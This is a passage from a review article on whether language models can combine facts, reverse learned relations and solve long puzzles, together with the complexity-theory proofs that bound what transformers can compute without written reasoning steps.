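In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) directly tested the objection about output length. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still had serious trouble at around eight, so long outputs were at most part of the problem. Two copies working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

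Results on River Crossing were very different once the tests included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved even the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that size allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats for 197 crossings, with no actor ever leaving their agent. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Success there depended much more on how tightly the rules limited the choices than on the number of moves.

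Gemini also had little difficulty with puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs and an 11-move solution. After dropping the impossible puzzles, the Apple team had relied on this one to argue that frontier models have trouble with constraints. The models they tested failed it, but Gemini, a reasoning model from the same period, did not, so the failure can't be a general property of such models.

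In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and steep drops, often of more than 50%, beyond a size that varied from task to task. They argue that a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching.

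Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. It compounds errors move by move, as Dziri and colleagues' formula does, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Here is what happens to a solver that knows the method perfectly and slips once in a thousand moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
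| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, but the solver is just as reliable at 12 disks as at six. So we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model is reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes are better evidence because they didn't occur at a constant rate. With five disks, it almost always made all 31 moves correctly. With 10, it typically went wrong at around move 100, and with 12, before move 50. If the error rate were constant, a bigger puzzle would give the model more chances to fail but wouldn't make it fail sooner. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable, so Shojaee and colleagues were right on this narrower point.

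### Joining two remembered facts

The question about Tesla and radon needs only two steps, but the model has to recall both facts from memory. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues named this difficulty the "compositionality gap". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the term refers to cases in which a model answers each single question correctly but fails the question that combines them. If a model knows both facts behind each of 100 such questions but answers only 60 correctly, its gap is 40%.

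The task is much easier when a model writes out its reasoning. Once it has written that Tesla died at 86, it only has to name element 86. If it answers immediately, it has to find the 86 in its earlier layers so that enough layers remain to look up the element. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* summarises studies of networks' internals, which found that the first lookup often succeeds but the later layers don't use its result.

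Scores on such questions can mislead, because a model may reach the answer without combining the facts. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands could say "Paris" just because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often occur together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes a test that excludes questions a model could guess and counts only those where it knows both facts. The best models combined the two facts in over 80% of cases when the linking item was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. The type of link made much less difference when models wrote out their reasoning.

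Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and three smaller models on such facts until they recalled each one perfectly. The models could then combine the facts well if they wrote out their reasoning. Without it, they did no better than chance and did not improve at any point in training. This is the starkest recorded failure to combine facts, but it probably understates what models can do with ordinary knowledge. A model sees a real fact in many different sentences during its original training, and may store it in a more usable form than a fact learned through brief fine-tuning.

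An informal test from 2026 used real facts and took more care than most to prevent lucky guesses. Its questions had so many possible answers that always giving the commonest one would score less than 5%. One three-step example asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. He died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. These are the best scores for immediate answers:

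| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

At four steps, every model was at or near chance. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The scores for Gemini and Opus come from runs in which the tester added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no useful information, but processing them lets the network do more computation before it has to answer. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. So part of the limitation is a shortage of computation, which written reasoning also relieves. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. To try to prevent it from reasoning, the tester wrote the start of its reply and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may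 still have occurred.

The test also settled a forecast from January 2023, when Leo Gao, an AI researcher, suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. He set two questions for them to answer by 2026. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 tries. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. Gemini 3 Pro got this right about 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 tries.

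Both questions require two facts and a sum, but the harder one also requires a lookup that depends on the sum. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini scored 89% when it only had to add two remembered numbers and 36% when it also had to use the sum to name an element. The number of facts seems to matter less than whether each lookup depends on the one before.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

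*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tests models' ability to follow a chain of facts separately from their ability to recall those facts. Its main tests cover large open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they had learned every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 misleading chains, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. By six steps, Kimi's accuracy had fallen to 29% and the other two models' accuracy to chance.

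So these models can follow a short chain in a single pass, and much of their difficulty is in recalling the links from memory. But the form of the question still matters a good deal. When the models had to name a point two links away in an abstract network, they were right only 9% to 40% of the time, though they could almost always name a direct neighbour. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, so increasing size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

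Networks don't learn to follow even a short chain of facts early on. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), published in November, reports on models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text. The test used about the simplest possible two-step question. Three sentences give three people's birth years, three more say who was born in the same year as whom, and the last asks for a year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. Changing the wording or the network's design didn't help. Large released models handle comparable questions well, so the skill must come from more size, more text or the later stages of training, but the experiment can't show which.

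### Verdicts on combining known parts

The failure on SCAN counts as "partly dissolved" because GPT-3's success depended on earlier training in English and on worked examples, both of which Lake and Baroni's experiment had excluded. The failure on long chains counts as "persisting" because Dziri and colleagues, and later the Apple team, had already reported that models do well on short ones. The clearest success rates for the Tower of Hanoi come from models released in 2025, so current models may well get past eight disks.

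| Claim | Conditions | Verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations: networks can't apply SCAN's rules to held-out commands (November 2017) | Learning from SCAN alone | Partly dissolved: 99.7% for GPT-3, with worked examples of how to split a command | At most 54 months, to May 2022 |
| Longer chains: accuracy falls towards zero as problems grow (May 2023) | Written reasoning, no tools | Persisting: steep drops on large puzzles in April 2026, though models manage much longer chains than before | Still open after 43 months |
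| Joined facts: models know two facts but often can't combine them (2022) | Immediate answer | Persisting: 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and at most 64% for three open models on two-step questions | Still open after about four years |

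## Reversing a learned relation, tested by fine-tuning on invented facts

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) claimed that a language model trained on "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A". A person who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" According to the claim, a model that has seen the fact only in the first order can't answer that question, and assigns Tereshkova's name no higher probability than a random name.

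Real facts are a poor test of whether a model can reverse a relation, because the web contains sentences about Tereshkova in both orders. A model that answers correctly may have read the reversed fact rather than inferred it, so the test needs facts that nobody had written down before.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund's team had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be turned around. These are the largest GPT-3's scores on newly worded questions:

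| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.

A model that scores zero might still have learned something, since training could raise the right name's probability without making it the most likely answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random one. In one run of the largest model, the right name averaged −10.47 and the random name −10.28, so the right name was, if anything, slightly less likely. They tested four model sizes, from 0.35 to 175 billion weights, with three runs each, and found no significant difference in any run. A 500-fold increase in size had greatly improved GPT-3's addition, but it made no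 difference here. Raising the number of training documents to 40,000 for the smallest model didn't help either.

### Tom Cruise's mother

The same team also tested GPT-4 on real facts, without fine-tuning. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given a parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

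The figures usually quoted for this result, 79% against 33%, understate the gap. The 33% reverse score covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs was 100% by construction.

But the reversed question is also harder for reasons unrelated to order. Many parents share a name with other people, so a model could have stored the fact and still not know which person the question meant. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing details about individuals, although Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4's training data stated each fact in one order or both.

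### What a training step changes

The likely cause is the training loss. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" lowers −log p(description | name), which changes what the network predicts after the name. The reversed question depends on p(name | description), which the loss for this sentence does not include because the name comes before the description.

The model would have learned both directions if the adjustment had also changed how the network represents "A Journey Through Time", so that the title led back to Barrington. But training adjusts the network only to improve the current prediction, and predicting the description from the name doesn't require a link back.

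*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier proof of this for a simplified one-layer network. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches 100%, while that of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

Roger Grosse and colleagues found evidence in larger models too, with up to 52 billion weights, by estimating how much individual training passages had influenced the models' answers. Passages in which A came before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than passages in the opposite order, and the same was true of translation from English into Mandarin. This asymmetry also appears when engineers edit a single fact in a finished model. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*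 (2026), the edit may change the forward answer but not the reverse one.

### The same fact in the prompt

The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it one of the invented statements and asked about it in the other direction. All four model sizes were right between 97% and 100% of the time. The model doesn't need a stored link between the name and the description, because both are in the prompt. Attention can find the description in the earlier statement and copy the name beside it.

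Some small models struggle to reverse a relation stated in the prompt when they have no worked examples. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt states who is whose father and the model must complete a sentence about the son. GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name, while the much larger Mistral-7B largely overcame the problem. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest GPT-2 completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly only 6% of the time. After further training on 50,000 sets of facts about invented people, it was correct 99% of the time for people who weren't in the training data.

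A modern model can therefore reverse a statement in its prompt, but it can't reverse a fact it learned in training.

### Word order or the meaning of "father"

Perhaps models fail because they never learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu and colleagues used a pair of questions to distinguish this explanation from one based on word order. Suppose the training text contains "Adam is the father of Ben" and nothing else about how the two are related.

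- "Who is the son of Adam?" requires the model to know that a father's child can be a son, but it keeps the order of the training sentence, Adam and then Ben.
- "Who is the father of Ben?" uses the same relation as the training sentence, but it puts Ben first.

Researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on text about invented people. For most families, the text included one statement about the father and one about the son, but for the test families it included only one of the two. Under the best settings, the networks answered more than 95% of questions in the original order correctly, so they had learned what the words mean. Their accuracy on questions in the reversed order was far lower. The gap was just as wide for relations such as friendship, which are their own inverse and so leave no separate inverse relation to misunderstand.

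The training text stated people's jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and for jobs the results in the two directions were nearly equal.

This is good evidence that word order is the cause. It also fits the 2023 experiment, because going from "Daphne Barrington is the director" to "the director is Daphne Barrington" requires no inverse relation. But the networks were small and learned from template sentences about a handful of relations. Zhu's team did not measure the gap between the two orders in a model trained on ordinary text.

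### Adding the other order to the training text

If word order is to blame, the obvious remedy is to train on each fact in both orders. More ordinary text won't supply both. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few things are mentioned very often and most are mentioned rarely. Even the whole internet may state a rare fact in only one order.

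Their own remedy was to train on every passage twice, once as written and once with its words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The reversed text is ungrammatical, but it puts the description before the name. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tests than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

A model can also write the missing sentences itself. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) introduced a method in which a model reads the training facts in its prompt, where reversal is easy, and writes out what follows from them. The method then adds these inferences to the training facts for fine-tuning.

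In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether a model trained this way learns to reverse facts in general. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts and added written-out implications for only one of them. The model improved at reversals on that set, but on the other it did no better than after plain fine-tuning, so it had learned the particular reversed facts it was shown rather than a general ability to reverse facts.

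### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to get a model to answer reversed questions without training it on the reversed facts. For example, a model trained on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob is asked who Bob's wife is. They added seemingly uninformative sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", none of which puts Bob before Alice.

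A toy version of their proof shows why this could work. A two-by-two table shows how strongly each name, Alice or Bob, calls up itself and the other. Many such tables would fit the training sentences. In the proof's simplified network, gradual training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when the rows are multiples of each other. The entry for the link from Bob to Alice is x.

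- **Forward fact only.** The link from Alice to Bob has to be 1. With the two identity links at 0, the norm is 1 + |x|. This is smallest at x = 0, so no reverse link forms.
- **Identity sentences added.** The links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob have to be 1 as well. For any x up to 1, the norm is now √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest at x = 1. Larger values of x only increase it.

With the identity sentences, the cheapest table that fits the training data contains the reverse link, although no sentence stated it.

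Ma's team tested the method on a real model by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to 50%, and results were similar for parents and children. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The result also depended on the exact wording. When "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the sentence about Alice's husband's wife, the model never learned to reverse, and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

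Some researchers had suggested that models trained to predict the next token can't reverse facts unless their training includes the reverse direction. The near-perfect score on one-token names refutes that. The method is still a weak practical remedy, because someone has to write extra sentences for every fact and it mostly fails on longer names.

### Training models to fill in blanks

Other remedies change what the model learns to predict. BERT and similar masked language models learn to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Masked diffusion models extend this to generating text, starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds.

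*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave early evidence that how a model is trained affects whether it can reverse a learned relation. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

The common explanation is that hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete, because the model is trained on "___ is B", with B to the right of the blank, while the reversed question is "B is ___", with B to the left. What the model learns with B in one position has to carry over to the other.

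They show what this could be in a one-layer network. B's support for the answer A is α × Y, where Y is how strongly B suggests A regardless of B's position, and α is how much the blank attends to that position. Training on "___ is B" increases Y, and "B is ___" uses the same Y with a different α. The carry-over therefore depends on the blank still attending to B when B moves to the other side. Jeon's team proved that the attention weights for the two positions tend to be positively correlated, but only under a statistical assumption that nobody has established for real models. Their experiments with two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fit this account.

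LLaDA's creators had tested it on famous Chinese poems, where the previous line is much harder to recall than the next. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) gives these results for 496 pairs of lines:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's two scores are close together mainly because it is much worse than GPT-4o at giving the next line. Still, it beat GPT-4o by eight points at giving the previous line, without special preparation for reversal.

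Diffusion models still fail at some reversals. *DiffER* (2026) reports that one model's performance collapsed on direct reversals such as "Whose parent is B?". It attributes the failure to names that are split into several tokens, training data that runs in one direction, and too few examples of how relations pair up.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store a single fact that it can reach from either end, or two separate entries. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which of these happens in networks trained to fill in blanks. They compared BERT-style training with a method for ordinary language models, in which the model is given a passage with hidden words and has to write out the complete passage. They trained networks from scratch on the abstract symbols and fine-tuned BERT and Google's Gemma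 3 4B on the other two sets.

| Invented facts | Next-token training | Hidden words, then full passage | BERT-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| The 2023 celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

In the first row, the network was trained in the ordinary way on 39,800 of the 40,000 possible statements, including both directions of nearly every fact, and still could not produce the 200 that were missing.

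Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without hiding A, the item the reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. The model has to be trained to predict A from B, because training it to predict B from A does not teach it the reverse.

The networks' internal numbers also suggest that a fact and its reverse are stored as two entries. The pattern for a fact was far from the pattern for its reverse. A simple classifier could not tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the step between that fact and another one. This was true even for completely unrelated facts in Gemma, but only for facts about the same subject in BERT. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible.

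This is consistent with the finding of Jeon's team that "___ is B" and "B is ___" share a stored entry. Both questions run from B to A, and in the team's account the link from A to B is also separate. Filling in blanks works because it turns one sentence into practice in both directions, so the model learns the reversed fact in training and doesn't need to infer it.

### Released models in 2025 and 2026

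The closest thing to a retest of the celebrity experiment is a Google study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which covers a wider range of facts. It asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It dropped questions with more than one right answer, which removes the problem of parents who share a name. To check whether a model had stored each fact, the study gave it the start of the Wikipedia passage and let the model continue the text.

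With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning added about 12 points to the direct score and 19 to the reverse score, bringing them to about 95% and 93%. A fact counted as known in a given direction only if the model answered correctly in most of eight tries, under two different wordings, which is a far stricter standard than one success in ten.

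When the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it. The evidence for recall trouble is good, but multiple choice can't show that the models have the association in both directions. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the club in the question, which uses only the forward fact.

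GPT-5's 93% doesn't demonstrate inference either, because facts from Wikipedia are fairly prominent and much of the web repeats them in other words and orders. GPT-4o's 34.3% on recalling the previous line of a poem may be closer to what happens when text almost always appears in one order, though people also find reciting backwards hard.

The best recent evidence on inference is Chaudhry's experiment, which also used the celebrities invented in 2023. After plain fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the people from their descriptions, even with 16 tries per question. The researchers had also trained it to produce the names at random, to make sure that they were available to it.

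Chaudhry and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before it answered. Asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the invented people one by one. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond designed a floating city and Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and rejected both. Each check went from name to description, so the model never had to reverse a relation. The training raised its score, but they report that accuracy on a single try stayed low, and well below what the same model achieved with all the facts in its prompt. The model sometimes misjudged a candidate, and it could not check a name it did not recall. It also had only 120 names to search, whereas with real people a model would first have to narrow down millions.

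### Verdicts on reversal

The claim about inference counts as "persisting". The high scores on invented facts come from small experimental networks or from changes to the training, and leading models have not matched them. Models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, but the original report already acknowledged this, so it doesn't change the verdict. The claim about real facts counts as "partly dissolved" because GPT-5 needs written reasoning to reach the threshold, whereas the 2023 test required short, direct answers.

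| Claim | Conditions | Verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring: a model trained only on "A is B" does not learn "B is A" (September 2023) | Ordinary next-token training, fact not in the prompt | Persisting: Gemini 2.5 Flash fails even with 16 tries; trained reasoning helps but leaves accuracy low | Still open after 39 months |
| Knowing: models often can't answer in reverse about real facts they have stored (September 2023) | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved: 74% for GPT-5, and about 93% with reasoning, on facts from Wikipedia | At most 23 months, to GPT-5 in August 2025, for the success with reasoning |

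Researchers could test both verdicts using real but obscure facts. Some developers publish their training text, so researchers could search it for facts that appear in only one order, then ask the trained model for the reverse. Berglund's team suggested this kind of search in 2023.

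## Proofs of what transformers cannot compute

Since 2019, researchers have proved several limits on what transformers can compute. Each proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has built yet. A failed experiment on reversal or multiplication is weaker evidence, because a better network may later succeed. The proven limits apply only to large enough inputs, and mostly to answers given without intermediate steps.

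### A fixed number of steps

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through attention and then does a small calculation of its own. Other positions can't use the result until the next layer. A longer prompt adds work to each layer, but a network with 50 layers still does 50 steps in sequence before it answers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

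This is a problem for tasks such as parity, which is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. People do something similar with stacked negations: "it is not true that he didn't call" means that he called, because two negations cancel out. The obvious method is to go through the string and keep a running verdict. For 10110 it looks like this:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
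|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

The answer is "odd." This method takes one step per bit, so 50 layers are enough for only about 50 bits. Combining bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the string. A network of fixed depth needs a method that takes the same number of steps at every length.

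### Parity and nested brackets

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Hahn proved the first limits of this kind. The strongest result assumes hard attention, in which each attention unit, or head, takes information only from the position it scores highest. Hahn showed that, for any such network, one can set a small share of the input bits so that they draw nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, and that limit does not grow with the length of the input.

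Suppose 9,000 bits of a 10,000-bit string are still free to vary, and the output depends on at most c = 1,000 of them. Flipping any one of the other bits, of which there are at least 8,000, changes the parity but not the output, so the network must get some strings wrong. The same argument covers nested brackets, where the task is to accept strings like ([]) and reject strings like ([)]. It doesn't cover every task on long strings. For example, a hard-attention network can check whether a string contains a 0, because a head only has to find one.

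Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which real transformers use and which takes a weighted average over all positions. With the weights held fixed, changing one symbol in a string of length n shifts the network's final internal numbers by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. On long strings, the numbers for "odd" and "even" become almost identical, and the network's predictions do no better than chance on the training penalty, −log p. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because even a tiny difference can favor the correct answer.

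Hahn also warned against reading too much into these results. For any maximum length, there is a transformer that gives the correct answer for every string up to that length, although a larger maximum requires more heads, more layers or larger weights.

### Threshold circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, dropped the assumption of hard attention. They assumed instead that the precision of the network's internal numbers, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. They proved that such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it answers immediately.

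TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with the same number of layers at every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a simple program can write out the circuit for each length.

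Parity is in TC⁰, so this theorem does not rule it out. A circuit for five bits needs three layers:

1. For each odd number k (1, 3 and 5), one gate checks for at least k ones and another for at most k.
2. A gate for each k combines the two results into "exactly k".
3. A final gate outputs 1, for "odd", if any of these is true.

The string 10110 has three 1s, so "exactly 3" is true and the circuit outputs 1. A thousand bits would require about 150 times as many gates but still only three layers. The circuit counts all the bits at once, which the running verdict does not do. Hard attention cannot count this way because each head attends to only one position.

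Problems that probably lie outside TC⁰ include solving systems of linear equations and directed reachability, which is deciding whether a driver can get from A to B through a network of one-way streets. Nobody has proved this. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem depends on no conjecture, but applying it to linear equations requires assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

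Merrill and Sabharwal call the general pattern a parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because they process all positions at once, but this also keeps the computation shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to far higher precision than any practical network uses. Essentially all known results on immediate answers placed transformers inside TC⁰ as of August 2026, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

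### John's mother's job

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a limit closer to everyday use. Their prompt lists everybody's mother, then everybody's job, and asks for the job of John's mother. Answering requires composing two functions, "mother of" and "job of", and they proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably once the lists are long enough.

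The proof imagines three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's job, and Xavier has to say what job John's mother has. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that, so she has to send the whole list of jobs. With n people and n possible jobs, the list takes n log₂ n bits.

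In an attention layer, Faye's message is very short because each head passes on only a weighted sum made up of d numbers and one total weight. With H heads and p bits of precision, the message is H(d + 1)p bits long. If this is R bits shorter than n log₂ n, the layer answers wrongly with a probability of at least R / (3n log₂ n), averaged over all possible lists and questions.

For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision passes on 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, enough for a list of about 5,300 people. A list of 10,000 people takes about 132,900 bits, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%. This lower bound never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

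This proof does not apply to models with a second layer, and leading models have many, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can look up her job. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their result covers only one layer, but suspected that deeper models share the weakness. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extended the idea to longer chains. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), that paper showed that a network with L layers can compose L functions in a row only if its width grows as a power of the prompt's length. Any given network can therefore fail on a long enough chain, but the result gives no reason to expect a deep network to fail at two links.

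Peng and colleagues also argued that no transformer of fixed depth can solve directed reachability on large inputs when it answers immediately. This argument assumes L ≠ NL, the conjecture that a computer with very little memory could solve more problems if it could make lucky guesses. They thought this explained much of what *Faith and Fate* found, including the failures at multiplication. The explanation doesn't work for multiplication, because although evaluating an arbitrary circuit is hard, multiplying two numbers is a special case long known to be in TC⁰.

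### What written steps change

These limits look very different when a model can write out steps before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their bound does not cover a model that reads its own output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they worked out how much difference the written steps make.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
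|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and probably still not directed reachability |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass, including parity |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Parity shows why writing intermediate steps helps. For 10110, the model can write whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even after each bit, giving "odd, odd, even, odd, odd". Each word depends only on the word before it and one new bit, so a shallow network can produce it. The general proof uses the same idea to show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each written token records one step of the machine, and attention retrieves whatever the machine last wrote at its current location.

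The construction assumes a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for networks with constant precision.

So the fixed-depth limits apply to immediate answers, not to language models in general. But a polynomial number of steps can still be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model that many times is likely to be impractical. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which add sequential steps without producing any words by passing the text through the same layers repeatedly.

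### Limits that relied on a refuted hypothesis

Many results in complexity theory depend on hypotheses that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Two of the best-known hypotheses concern satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the worst cases need exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. Under the strong version, SETH, no method does substantially better than trying every choice for formulas with long enough clauses.

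Both hypotheses are false. Anthropic and OpenAI posted refutations in October 2026 (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026), and a simpler one followed a month later (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

Several published limits on transformers assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that the time to compute attention must grow with the square of the prompt's length unless SETH is false. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) also assumed SETH for further cases, and *Training Tensor Attention Efficiently* (2024) assumed it for a more elaborate kind of attention. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) used SETH to argue that no faster design could match transformers at certain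 tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a large set of documents.

These conclusions have lost their support, but that doesn't make them false. The proofs showed that a fast way to compute attention would give a fast way to solve satisfiability. A fast way to solve satisfiability doesn't give a fast way to compute attention. They also concern how long it takes to run a model, or whether a cheaper design could replace it, and not what a transformer can compute. The limits on computation rest on other foundations:

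| Limit | Unproven assumption | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention cannot compute parity (Hahn) | None | Stands |
| Immediate answers stay inside TC⁰ (Merrill and Sabharwal) | None | Stands |
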